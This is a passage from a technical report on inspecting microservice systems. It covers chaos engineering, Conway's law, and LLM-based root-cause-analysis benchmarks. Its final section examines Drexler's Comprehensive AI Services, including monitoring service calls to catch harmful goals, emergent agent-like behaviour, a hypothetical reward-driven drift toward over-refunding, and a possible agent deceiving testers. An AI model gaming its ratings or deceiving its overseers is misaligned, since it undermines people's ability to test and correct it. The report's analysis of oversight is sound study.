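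Suppose the shop keeps recent prices in a cache, and the trace of a successful checkout shows that it used the cart service, the cache and the payment service. (The stock and email services are left out to keep the example short.) Let K, C and M stand for the failure of each. Judging by this trace, a set of faults could stop the checkout if it includes

K or C or M.

The program tries C, and disables the cache for a similar checkout. The checkout succeeds anyway, because the cart service gets its prices from the price service instead. There are now two known ways to succeed, and a set of faults has to block both. If P stands for the failure of the price service, the condition becomes

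(K or C or M) and (K or P or M).

A solver, which finds ways to make such a formula true, gives three minimal answers: K alone, M alone, or C and P together. The program can therefore skip testing P alone and go directly to the pair. Every experiment reveals either a weakness or a backup, which narrows the choice of later experiments.

The original research version of this method ran each request repeatedly in a simulation. Netflix couldn't repeat a customer's request, because its data and software changed constantly. Alvaro and colleagues instead grouped requests that used the same set of services, and treated the next request in a group as a repeat of the last. They had to guess each request's group when it arrived, using details such as its web address and the customer's type of device. The experiments at Meta described earlier suggest that such guesses can be unreliable, but Netflix's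 program used more details than a service's name and acted only on high-confidence guesses.

The researchers also had trouble defining success. They relied on reports from customers' devices because some services reported success even when the customer saw an error. Some faults stopped these reports, so the researchers treated a missing report as a failure. To avoid false alarms, they repeated each experiment on several requests and counted a weakness only if more than 75% of the requests failed.

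Their main test was the request that starts the Netflix application and loads a customer's first list of videos. It involves dozens of services, and they estimated that trying every combination of faults would take about 2^100 experiments. Their program covered the possibilities in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures, several of which required more than one fault. Netflix engineers had earlier reported only five failures from about 200 experiments (The Register, 2016), so the total may have depended on when or how they counted.

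The comparison with 2^100 is less impressive than it looks. If losing the payment service is enough to stop a checkout, nobody needs to test the other combinations that include that failure, which are half of the total. A comparison with 200 random experiments, or 200 chosen by experts, would be more informative, but Alvaro and colleagues don't report one for Netflix. They do say the research version needed far fewer runs than random testing to find faults in smaller systems.

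The program also covered only the combinations it could infer from traces. If a trace was missing a call, the program couldn't detect that the called service mattered. It didn't account for the order of events either, so it could have missed a fault like the one that began the AWS outage of October 2025.

### Handing the experiments to language models

Even when the search for weaknesses is automatic, someone has to define normal behaviour and repair the weaknesses. In *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri (2025) used language models to automate the whole process. Their system, ChaosEater, reads the configuration files for a group of services and selects what to measure. It then writes short programs to check the measurements, injects faults, and edits the configuration files until the checks pass.

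The researchers tested ChaosEater on a demonstration shop with 29 configuration files, in which the front end had only one copy and every other service had two. ChaosEater fixed this weakness in four of five runs, each of which took 25 minutes and cost about $0.84. It also fixed a much smaller system, set never to restart after a crash, in all five runs, which took 11 minutes and cost $0.21 each. These were easy targets, since each had one planted weakness visible in the files. However, the researchers used a 2024 model, GPT-4o, and current models would probably do better. They limited ChaosEater to development environments for security reasons, so it can't yet show how a live system behaves.

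Language models can also invent faults that fixed rules don't include. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services. Faults written by a language model caused a wider range of failures, while a rule-based tool was easier to control and repeat. More of the rule-based tool's failures also spread beyond the component where they started, which makes them useful for studying how components interact.

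In *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), AI agents wrote 800 plans for causing faults, and the researchers rejected 46 of them because the symptoms were unstable or impossible to diagnose. That filter was sensible for creating diagnosis test cases, but an inspector would also want to find faults without obvious symptoms, such as a double charge. Researchers have begun to inject faults into the messages between AI agents too, as in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026).

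### How far the results can be trusted

An experiment's results go out of date as the software changes. Basiri and colleagues wrote that Netflix's engineers changed its code and settings hundreds of times a day, and that any change could create a new weakness. Netflix therefore ran Chaos Monkey continuously on weekdays, and once a month practised losing an entire Amazon region by sending that region's customers to other regions. If a company spent 2.4 years testing every pair of services, its early results would be out of date long before it finished.

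Engineers also have to limit the harm from deliberate failures. Netflix's automated experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five, affect at most 5% of a region's traffic at a time, and stop if too many customers have trouble. The platform counts successful and failed video starts every second, because Netflix's usual metrics are about five minutes old. These precautions add complicated code. Hochstein shows an error from the fault-injection code, which was in a library that every application shared.

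Small experiments miss some of the worst failures. A retry storm may begin only when a large share of calls fail, so cutting off 1% of customers might never trigger one. A fault that affects one brand of television can also go unnoticed when results are averaged across all customers. Stopping an experiment can't undo some kinds of harm. If the shop's engineers deliberately dropped the bank's replies to see whether customers were charged twice, some might really be charged twice, so a simulator would be better for that test.

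As with tracing and replay, the calls between services give engineers a convenient place to inject faults. Monoliths could probably be tested this way too, although High Scalability, an engineering blog, claims they can't be. Netflix injects its faults through libraries inside each program, and a monolith's programmers could add similar code around its internal calls. Like Dapper, Netflix's method relied on shared libraries, and it became harder to apply as teams adopted languages other than Java.

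Most of the published evidence comes from companies that had already chosen to run failure experiments. Twitter reported that six months of failure testing had exposed many vulnerabilities, and that some large simulated failures had no effect on users. Neither Twitter's report nor Netflix's papers compare the company's outages with those at similar companies that don't run such experiments. Experiments on live systems may also be less common than the principles of chaos engineering suggest. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, found surprisingly few sources that discussed running experiments in production.

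## Who understands the whole when each team owns a part?

Specialists who look for weaknesses in a large system have to interview one team after another, because each team knows mainly its own services. If a different team owns each of the online shop's five services, the cart team knows when its service repeats a request, and the payment team knows how the bank handles repeated requests. An engineer investigating a double charge needs both facts, but each team may be unaware that the other team's fact matters.

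How a company divides its people into teams therefore affects what anyone can find out about its software. According to an argument much older than microservices, this division also shapes the software.

### Conway's law

In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) drew a system as a diagram, with circles for its parts and lines for their connections. He then worked out what a similar diagram of the system's designers would look like.

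1. Some group designed each part, though one group may have designed several.
2. If two parts communicate, their designers must have agreed on an interface, so the two groups must have communicated as well.
3. If two parts don't communicate, their designers had nothing to negotiate.

The lines between groups therefore match the lines between parts. If each group designed one part, the organization's diagram is identical to the system's, and if some groups designed several, it is a condensed version of the system's. Conway concluded that organizations can only produce designs that copy their own communication structures. Many designs might do the same job, but a company can't effectively pursue one that requires conversations its people don't have. If the shop's price and stock teams never talk, the price service probably won't discount overstocked shoes, even if that would be good business.

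Conway's evidence was a few anecdotes. For example, one organization assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. The first ran in five phases and the second in three. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he hadn't proved his thesis. Fred Brooks later named the thesis "Conway's law" in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects.

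In a footnote, Conway concedes that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. The second step looks weak for services, because the cart team can read the price service's published interface and start calling it without speaking to the price team. Callers also depend on behaviour that nobody promised, and several teams' retries can multiply without the teams discussing it. An inspector who used the organization chart as a map of the software would miss these connections.

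### From observation to advice

Conway described what tends to happen, and practitioners later turned his observation into a method in which a company chooses its architecture first and then arranges its teams to match. Kelly, in *Empirical research supports Conway's Law*, reasons that if the law holds, designing software "starts with the organization". Lewis and Fowler follow a similar logic when they advise giving each service to one team built around a business capability.

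The method requires managers to know the right architecture before anyone has built it, and Conway doubted that they could. He recommended organizing designers according to who needs to communicate. But who needs to communicate depends on the current design, and he thought the first design was almost never the best. He therefore wanted organizations to stay lean and flexible. A company that sets up five permanent teams for five services will probably get those five services, and may find it hard to adopt a better division later.

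Conway also used his argument to explain why large systems tend to fall apart during development. Managers under pressure assign too many people to a project. The number of pairs of people who could talk to each other grows with roughly half the square of the number of people, from 45 pairs among ten people to 4,950 among 100. Managers then have to restrict communication so that people can get work done, and the system's structure reflects the resulting gaps in communication.

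### Matched pairs of programs

*Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) tested the law by comparing programs that did similar jobs but came from different kinds of organization. Some came from large open-source projects, whose developers were loosely organized. GnuCash, for instance, had 138 contributors in 27 countries. The others came from tightly organized developers, mostly small teams that worked for one company at one site.

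The researchers calculated each program's propagation cost, the average share of its files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of calls. If the shop's five sections were files, the cart would depend on all five (counting itself), the price section on itself and stock, and the other three only on themselves. The propagation cost would be 5 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10 dependencies out of a possible 25, or 40%.

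| Type of program | Loosely organized | Tightly organized |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, similar size | Linux, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

The loosely organized developers produced the less entangled program every time, by a factor of two to six. (The paper's abstract gives "up to a factor of eight", which doesn't match its own figures.) Gnumeric was the most entangled of the open-source programs, and the researchers found that one person had made almost 40% of the changes. That fits the law, though they looked for an explanation only after seeing the result.

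People who talk less may divide software more cleanly because they have to. Colleagues in one office can ask each other how a section works, so they can cope with code that depends on it in many ways. Open-source founders may also choose a modular design deliberately, since volunteers won't join a project if they have to learn all of it first. Or perhaps only modular projects attract enough volunteers to be included in a study like this one. MacCormack and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. They also compared only a few pairs of programs, matched by type and size, so other differences between the programs could have affected the results.

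These were all desktop programs, operating systems and databases, which means their loosely organized developers limited dependencies without turning every part into a service. MacCormack and colleagues also report that the commercial managers they work with almost always believe their designs are highly modular. The diagrams these managers draw rarely match the calls between files.

### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

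If divided knowledge causes mistakes, the parts of a program that many scattered people worked on should fail more often. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tested this on the 3,404 binaries (compiled files) that made up Windows Vista. They measured eight properties of each binary, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had left Microsoft, and the lowest level of the hierarchy at which one manager's staff had made at least three-quarters of the edits.

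They used these measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release, and compared the results with predictions from more common measures.

| Basis of the prediction | Flagged binaries that were failure-prone | Failure-prone binaries that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
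| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of code that tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational measures did best in both columns, and did about as well when the researchers built the model on two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. So a manager could have predicted a binary's failures better by knowing only who had worked on it than by knowing only how complex its code was.

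The comparison was a little uneven. One of the eight "organizational" measures was the number of edits, which also appears in the model based on code changes, and the model based on earlier bugs used only a single number. The study also doesn't show that scattered teams caused the failures, since a difficult binary may need work from engineers all over the company.

### Do the right people talk to each other?

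Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, looked more directly at coordination. They studied a data-storage system with 114 developers and a car-electronics system with 380, and calculated which developers needed to coordinate from

*C* = *A* × *D* × *A*ᵀ.

Here *A* records who changed which files, *D* records how often each pair of files had changed together before, and *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped. Suppose Ana edits the cart's code and Ben edits the price code, and those two files have changed together six times. Their entry in *C* is 1 × 6 × 1 = 6, and any number above zero means they need to coordinate. The researchers then calculated the share of these pairs that had a way to coordinate, such as belonging to the same team. If ten pairs needed to coordinate and four of them shared a team,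 the match would be 0.4.

Files had fewer failures when the match was better. The estimated chance that a file would need a repair was 18.6% lower at the highest observed team match than at the lowest in the storage project, and 7.6% lower in the car project, with other factors held at their averages. Developers also finished tasks sooner when the match was better. Each kind of match had a fairly small effect on its own, but together they were the second most important factor in completion time in the storage project, after experience. These results are correlations, and two people on the same team could easily have talked but may not have.

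The people a developer needed to talk to kept changing. In an average month, a developer on the car project needed to coordinate with about 26 others, including about five they hadn't needed to coordinate with the month before. The team match declined over time in both projects, so even a company that had arranged its teams perfectly at the start would have had to keep rearranging them. Innovative work may make this harder. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign* (2017) found that such work increases the mismatch, because engineers understand the modules imperfectly and focus on the wrong dependencies.

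A small group did much of the work that crossed team boundaries. In the storage project, 18 of the 114 developers made half of all the changes. Their tasks increasingly involved other teams, and they became good at reaching the right people through chat and the task-tracking system. The other developers never became good at this. A company in this position depends heavily on a few people's knowledge of how the parts fit together, and might not realise how heavily until some of them leave.

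### What engineers learn during an incident

In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare incidents their companies had handled. Their report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, opens with Woods' theorem, which holds that as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any one person's model of it "decreases rapidly". Despite its name, this is a generalization from experience. According to the report, it happens because engineers never see running software directly. They see screens, logs and charts, and infer the rest from a mental picture that is always incomplete and goes out of date as others change the system.

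In one of the incidents, a normally reliable group of servers was starting up extremely slowly. Even listing the files on the main server took minutes. Engineers found nothing unusual in that server, the other servers or the network. They switched to a backup server, which seemed to help until it slowed down too. They then began preparing for a major outage.

Logging caused the problem. The main server sent its log messages to a program called Logstash, which had started to accept them only occasionally. Unsent messages filled the server's network buffer, and its own logging system began to stall. This would normally have done much less harm, but the server also ran a program that recorded every command the engineers typed, for audits and incident reviews. Each command had to wait while this program tried to write to the stalled log. When the engineers stopped Logstash, the server finished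 starting.

So a tool the company had installed to make its system easier to inspect was blocking the commands engineers needed to inspect it. Anyone who had thought of the command recorder and Logstash together might have guessed the cause quickly, but the engineers didn't consider a downstream problem until late in the incident. SNAFUcatchers write that people in all the cases discovered dependencies they hadn't appreciated, and that a common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way."

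In another case, engineers tried to install a new version of a web server program on one test machine and accidentally started installing it on several hundred. The new version wouldn't start. The site stayed up partly because the update program on a few machines was already broken, which left them running the old version.

Incidents make people combine their partial knowledge of the system. One or two engineers started investigating, and others joined when they noticed the trouble or someone asked them to help. They proposed and discarded explanations quickly, mostly over chat and in person, and relied on raw logs and basic commands more than on their monitoring tools. Explaining the situation to each newcomer took time away from solving it. At review meetings days or weeks later, people filled in technical details and described what they had been thinking. A company's best account of how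 its services work together may come from these meetings, but each one covers only the parts of the system involved in the incident.

The SNAFUcatchers report covers only three cases, all of which the companies chose themselves and had handled successfully. It doesn't include a comparison with monoliths or measure how accurate anyone's mental picture of the system was.

### Owners, catalogues and domains

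Wang and colleagues interviewed 21 microservice practitioners and surveyed 37 in a follow-up, all from teams with at least two years' experience of microservices. The practitioners considered a well-defined owner for each service essential, because the owner protects the service's design and can troubleshoot it fastest. But the interviewees' teams typically had eight or nine members and were responsible for a median of 15 services, and one team had 50 services. Few members of a team are therefore likely to know all its services well, and the owner of one service may not know what its callers do.

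Companies can make owners easier to find with a service catalogue, a searchable directory that lists each service's purpose, owner, interface and known dependencies. Cataldo and Herbsleb's results suggest that helping developers find the right colleague would be worthwhile, although they didn't test a catalogue. A catalogue that people update by hand would go out of date quickly at a company like Meta, where nobody coordinates which services are created. It also contains only what someone thought to write down. An entry for the payment service might correctly name its owner and all its callers without mentioning that a repeated request charges the customer twice.

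Another remedy is to group related services into domains and let outsiders call each domain only through a single interface. This applies information hiding to whole groups of services. A hundred separate services have 9,900 possible one-way links. Grouped into ten domains of ten, they have 90 possible links between domains and 90 inside each domain, for a total of 990. Most engineers could then learn the ten domains and the details of only their own. The grouping would help less in an incident like the Logstash one, where the problem spread through logging that every domain might share.

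### Nobody understands a large monolith either

Defenders of decomposition can fairly reply that one person couldn't understand a very large monolith. Windows Vista shipped as one product and had more than 50 million lines of code. At one line per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, a person would need about seven years to read it all and would forget most of it in that time.

Vista's engineers also had limited knowledge of its parts, even though the software was kept together. Nagappan and colleagues found that an average of 31 engineers worked on each binary that had shipped in an earlier version of Windows. Of those 31, only two had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the release before Vista, and 14 had never contributed code to any earlier release.

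It therefore makes more sense to compare how the two designs divide knowledge than to compare a decomposed system with a monolith that somebody fully understands. Services have an advantage when each has one clear owner, because an engineer investigating the double charge knows whom to ask about payments. In a monolith, dozens of people may have edited the payment section, and none may feel responsible for it. But an engineer with access to a monolith's code can follow the purchase from the cart into the payment section without asking anyone. With services, that engineer may need access to five teams' code and records, and someone from each team to explain them.

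## Can automated diagnosis find the cause from recorded data?

An engineer who needs five teams to explain a double charge might prefer a program that reads all five teams' records and identifies the cause. Researchers call this task root-cause analysis. The program receives the logs, metrics and traces from an incident, usually along with some from a normal period just before it. It then ranks the services that might have caused the problem, starting with the most likely. In some tests, it must also identify what went wrong and when. In most tests, researchers know the right answer because they caused the fault themselves.

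Automated diagnosis also tests whether the telemetry contains enough information to identify the cause of a fault. The program works only from recorded data, without the engineers' memory of how they built the system or the payment team's explanation of a log message. If it regularly finds the cause, the data must be sufficient. Failure to find it is harder to interpret, because the data may have lacked the evidence or the program may have missed it.

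### A slow database and the wrong suspect

Suppose the shop's stock and payment services share a database, which slows down and adds 300 milliseconds to each service's work. Nobody has set up telemetry for the database. A common kind of diagnosis program works in three steps.

It first looks for abnormal services. One way is to score each service by how far its response time has moved from normal, compared with how much that time usually varies:

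score = |time now − normal average| ÷ normal standard deviation.

| Service | Normal average (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) | Time now (ms) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 900 | 100 | 1,500 | 6 |
| Price | 20 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Stock | 30 | 5 | 330 | 60 |
| Payment | 800 | 100 | 1,100 | 3 |
| Email | 30 | 5 | 30 | 0 |

Stock and payment both slowed by 300 milliseconds, but stock's score is 20 times higher because its response time normally varies little, while payment's depends on the bank.

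Next, the program builds a graph of influence by linking each service to the services it calls, since a slow service delays its callers. Here the cart has links to the other four.

Finally, the program ranks the candidates with a random walk. The walk starts at the cart, where customers notice the delay, and follows a random link, favoring services with higher scores. It goes to stock with probability 60 ÷ 63, or about 95%, and otherwise to payment. Neither has any further links, so the walk ends there and stock ranks first. The engineers restart the stock service, but checkouts stay slow.

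If the traces had included calls to the database, both routes would have continued to it and every walk would have ended there. But an engineer might have found the cause even without a record of those calls. Two services slowed by the same amount at the same moment, which suggests a problem with something they share. The program discards this evidence when it converts the times into scores.

Some methods don't use the graph. *TORAI* (Pham, Ha and colleagues, 2026) scores services in a similar way from whatever metrics, logs and traces exist, then analyses groups of services with similar symptoms. This helps when a service has metrics but no traces. However, it scores a missing source as zero, so a database with no telemetry would look healthy.

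### Older tests were too easy

Many published methods scored well on public benchmarks, but Fang, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks were too simple (*Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, 2025, presented at the software engineering conference FSE in 2026). They wrote a crude program that raises an alert when a metric crosses a threshold, when a service becomes several times slower, or when a service's logs suddenly contain many words like "ERROR". The program then picks the service with the most alerts as the cause.

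On seven of 11 older datasets, this program's first answer was right more often than that of the published method it was compared with. Six of those seven comparisons were against the same method, which uses only metrics, so they don't show that the crude program beats published methods in general. But the datasets were easy. In 68% of the cases, only the faulty service had strong symptoms, so a program just had to find the most abnormal service. In another 18%, no service had strong symptoms. Only 14% resembled the slow database, where symptoms were stronger somewhere other than at the fault.

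Fang and colleagues then built a harder benchmark on a version of TrainTicket with 50 services. They injected 9,152 faults, such as killed services, delayed messages and changed clocks, while simulated customers took varied routes through the booking process. For each fault, they recorded four minutes of normal operation and four of failure, then redeployed the whole system. They kept only the 1,430 faults, about 16%, that made user requests noticeably slower or more likely to fail. Many of the others were too weak or were in code that the simulated customers never triggered.

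On this benchmark, 11 published methods named the right service first in 21% of cases on average. The best, MicroRCA, which uses a dependency graph and a random walk, scored 37%. The crude program scored 28%, higher than seven of the 11. An engineer who checked the crude program's first five answers would have found the right service in 80% of cases, more often than with any of the published methods.

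Fang and colleagues studied why at least ten of the 12 programs had failed in 262 cases, and found three patterns. One was scale: some methods were too slow to use during an incident. The slowest took more than 15 minutes on average to analyse eight minutes of data. Another was observability blind spots, meaning missing or contradictory telemetry. For example, the researchers had deliberately left databases unmonitored, and sometimes a log contained an error while the trace showed success.

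In the remaining pattern, modelling bottlenecks, the methods' assumptions didn't fit the fault. For example, one method assumes that faults make events more frequent, so when a fault kills a service and its events stop, the method treats their absence as normal. Fang and colleagues also count lost signals like this as a blind spot, but the records show that the events stopped, so a better method could use that information.

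### From 11% to 87%

Language models can interpret log messages and decide where to look next, but their first results were poor. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tested them on 335 failures from three business systems, with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. In January 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fully solved 11.3% of the cases. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists a score of 34.9% for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. An answer must get every item the question asks for right, which can include the faulty component, the type of fault, and its starting time to within a minute.

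Newer models are much better at naming the faulty component. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on 90 cases from eight public collections. In the most accurate setup, which was also one of the simplest, a model was given the telemetry files and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to write its own analysis code. In the table, "cheaper models" means an average over two or three inexpensive models.

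| Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 5.5% |
| Fang and colleagues' crude program | 33.3% |
| Best statistical method | 38.9% |
| Best agent with a partly fixed procedure, cheaper models | 53.3% |
| Codex, cheaper models | 77.2% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.0% |

With Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol took 105 seconds and cost about 15 cents per case. With more time to reason, it reached 88.9% in a single run. Bi and colleagues couldn't afford to test Anthropic's strongest models, so higher scores may already be possible. They also didn't test engineers on the same cases, so their results don't show whether the models do better than people.

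One case shows why the freer agents did better. In a shop similar to the one in this report's examples, a faulty setting left the inventory service with no running copies to receive requests. The cart's calls failed and its error rate rose, while inventory stopped receiving traffic and reported no errors. The best statistical method detects increases, so it ranked the drop in inventory's requests 372nd of 373 measurements. An agent with a partly fixed procedure chose steps that didn't include reading the logs, and it named the cart as the cause. Codex and two other simple setups all found a message in the cart's logs showing that inventory had refused its connections, and they named inventory, even with a cheaper model.

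The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the agent with the fixed procedure. It was designed for alerts that state the type of fault, but Bi and colleagues withheld this information because it would give away the answer. That agent also did better than Codex on the 12 cases from one collection, 72% to 67%. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, examined a similar problem across 11 subsystems. They note that engineers often assume that the method with the best overall average is also best for their own system, but it may not be.

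### Why other tests give lower scores

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a set of 59 incidents, could give an engineer a very different impression. The best model scored 47% when the benchmark launched in May. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page showed GPT-5.6 Sol in the lead with 56.2% and the newer GPT-6 Astra outside the top three.

The difference in scoring rules probably explains part of the gap. On ITBench-AA, a model that misses any of the true causes scores zero, and one that finds them all loses credit for each extra component it names. A model that names the only true cause and one symptom scores 50%. Bi and colleagues' main measure counts only the first answer, so the same list would score 100% if the true cause came first.

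*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such rules matter. Across 11 models and 500 cases, the models named at least one faulty service 76.0% of the time, but exactly the right set only 20.7% of the time. The researchers had also worked out how each fault spread to the symptom users noticed. In 61.5% of cases, the models named a faulty service and connected it to the symptom by a verified path. So in roughly a fifth of the cases where a model named a faulty service, it didn't correctly explain how that service had caused the symptom. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants to know which service to restart, but it matters to an auditor who relies on the explanation.

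### Missing evidence or poor reasoning?

The 87% also depends on which cases Bi and colleagues left out. In 56 of the 542 cases they screened, about 10%, neither an AI judge nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the telemetry. They excluded these, along with cases that had incomplete data or other problems. Excluding cases without evidence makes sense for comparing methods, since no method can find evidence that isn't there. But if a company's incidents lacked evidence equally often, even a perfect program could reliably diagnose only about 90% of them.

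In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tried to separate mistakes in reasoning from mistakes caused by ambiguous data. After GPT-5.2 attempted a case from OpenRCA, they gave it the right answer and asked it to find a chain of evidence leading to that answer. If it found one, they called the original mistake a reasoning gap, and otherwise they called it data ambiguity. In 69 of 70 cases from one system, the faulty component had at least some abnormal readings.

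This method probably overstates how often the evidence was sufficient. A model given the answer can make a plausible case for it from readings that would not have been enough to identify it. Two engineers mostly agreed with the model's labels, but they had also seen the answers.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Gopal and Krishnan used the model's reports on one copy of the system to write rules about which patterns indicate which faults. They gave GPT-5.2 these rules for 78 cases from another copy. It fully solved 28 cases, compared with 11 without the rules, from the same telemetry. So for many of the cases it had failed, the records contained enough information to find the cause with the help of the rules. However, the rules came from past incidents with known causes, which a new system doesn't have.

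Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, found similar mistakes in 5,000 runs by AI agents. In one, the agent reached the faulty service but never checked its metrics, then went back to the symptom and named the wrong service. The researchers built an add-on that makes agents check their conclusions against the evidence. It raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in every setup they tested.

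Poor reasoning is the more hopeful explanation for anyone who has to inspect a decomposed system. If the evidence is in the records, a company can get better answers with a better model and without changing any of its services, even for an incident it recorded last year.

Missing evidence is harder to fix, because someone has to add telemetry before the next incident. Suppose the shop's database can slow down, and so can the link between it and the shop's services. If both faults leave identical records, no program can tell them apart. In a decomposed system, the missing evidence may also have to come from a team or supplier that sees no reason to collect it.

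These tests also cover only some of the ways systems fail. In 87 of Bi and colleagues' 90 cases, the right answer is a single component, and they excluded most cases with several faults. Naming one component works when a database breaks, but a retry storm may have no broken component to name. Fang and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include metastable failures, though a list of suspected components may be the wrong form of answer for such failures.

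## Why would AI built from services be easier to inspect?

Diagnosis programs can often identify a faulty service from its telemetry, without reading its code. Eric Drexler's case for AI built from services relies on a similar approach. He expects people to learn about such a system mainly by controlling and watching what passes between its parts, because they may be unable to understand the parts themselves.

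### Drexler's proposal

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many AI systems each perform a limited kind of task, such as translating text or designing aircraft. Together they could do anything people wanted, because developing new services would itself be one of the services. He offered this as an alternative to the common picture of advanced AI as one general agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Shah (2019), in a summary with the same title, defines a service as any AI system that does a particular task within set limits on its output, resources and time. This is broader than a microservice, since several AI services could run inside one program.

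Drexler writes that in software, breaking high-level functions into lower-level ones "has been essential to making systems comprehensible, implementable, and maintainable", and he expects the same principles to work for superintelligent services. He presents this as the lesson of decades of engineering but cites no measurements. Like Parnas's argument, the lesson supports good boundaries in any program, whether or not its parts run as separate services.

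A programmer can read the price service's code, but a modern AI system learns from examples and stores what it learns as a huge collection of numbers that people mostly can't interpret. Drexler accepts this and warns against assuming "pervasive transparency". AI services therefore lack the clearest advantage of microservices, which is that each part is small enough to read. Inspectors have to rely on the connections between parts, which in ordinary software are often harder to follow than the parts themselves.

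### Inspecting parts that nobody can read

Suppose the online shop handles complaints with four AI services. One reads the customer's message, one finds the order, one decides whether to give a refund, and one writes the reply. Drexler describes several ways to inspect such a system without understanding what happens inside each service.

One way to make AI built from services easier to inspect is to limit the information that crosses each boundary between them. If information is missing from everything a system receives, in training and in use, it will be missing from the system's outputs too. A service that replies to customers can't reveal card numbers it never receives, however it encodes its messages. This is most useful for an outside audit, because the card company's auditor can check what enters the service instead of trying to interpret its internals. The limit is less reliable for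 facts that the service can infer. For example, it might guess roughly where a customer lives from the delivery time. The auditor also has to find every route by which a card number could arrive, including a customer typing one into a complaint.

Developers can also give a service an outside tool for part of its work. Drexler argues that if training favors efficiency, a system with access to a good tool won't develop the same ability internally, so it will have to call the tool. If the refund service had a calculator, each calculation would then leave a record. This would help engineers explain a £400 refund on a £40 pair of shoes, because they could see which figures the service had entered. It would also help with component-level inspection, since a calculator is easy to test. But Drexler supports the claim about training with reasoning, not an experiment. A refund service based on a general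 language model may already know how to multiply, so a missing call to the calculator wouldn't prove that it did no arithmetic.

Watching which services a task calls can reveal what the task is about, which Drexler describes as a kind of "mind reading". A system that organizes food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it also called services for making neurotoxins and putting them in food, that might trigger a warning, even if nobody understood how any of the services worked. This is a form of whole-system inspection, and records of these calls would also help to explain events afterwards. Like tracing, which it resembles, this method can miss calls, so a broken trace could hide the important one.

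Finally, Drexler says that systems with distinct components allow testing of both the components and the whole. Testers could examine the refund service alone, for example, as well as all four services together. He thinks testing components separately would be especially valuable for one that predicts what people want, because testers could examine it without wondering whether a larger agent around it had a reason to deceive them. Software experience suggests that testing the whole system would still be necessary, because the queue and the retrying program that Waldo and colleagues described would each have passed its own tests.

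Shah's summary goes further, concluding that because services communicate through clearly defined channels, "the system is interpretable and transparent, even though each service may be opaque". That seems too strong. The channels in the shop would show that the refund service received a complaint about torn shoes and approved £40, but not which part of the complaint led to the approval. At Meta's scale, even finding all the channels is hard.

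### When services combine in unexpected ways

Drexler concedes that some combinations of stable components could show "problematic emergent behaviors of unexpected kinds". He also warns that connected services might start to act like an agent with goals that nobody intended and calls for more research on how to prevent this.

The shop's complaint system could develop a mild version of the problem. Suppose the shop retrains the reply service to earn higher customer ratings and the refund service on past cases that customers rated highly. Customers give higher ratings when a reply hints at a refund and when they receive one. After several rounds of retraining, the shop might be refunding almost anyone who complains. Testing each service separately might not reveal the change, because the reply service would still write polite, accurate replies and the refund service would still match its training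 examples.

Drexler expects developers to notice and avoid designs that behave unexpectedly, perhaps with help from AI. He thinks this is inherently easier than controlling a self-modifying agent that might be working against them. He may be right, but a system can be easier to control than such an agent and still be hard to control. AWS engineers had worked on metastable failures for years before the October 2025 outage, yet they had no established procedure for the one that occurred.

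Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, is skeptical of many of Drexler's conclusions but thinks researchers should study how systems made of bounded parts behave and whether they are safer or more dangerous than the alternatives. Ngo points out that the proposal depends on each service having a specific, known task. Without that requirement, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service. Dividing the brain into lobes gives neuroscientists useful names for its parts but doesn't let them predict what a person is about to do. Ngo doubts that people could understand the most effective way to divide up the work, because they don't know how the best internal representations work. If developers let training determine the parts and the signals between them, the connections in the resulting modular system could be as hard to understand as its components.

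### Components without an exact specification

Reasoning about one software component at a time depends on specifications, such as the requirement that the price service return the total for a list of items. Many learned components have no specification this exact.

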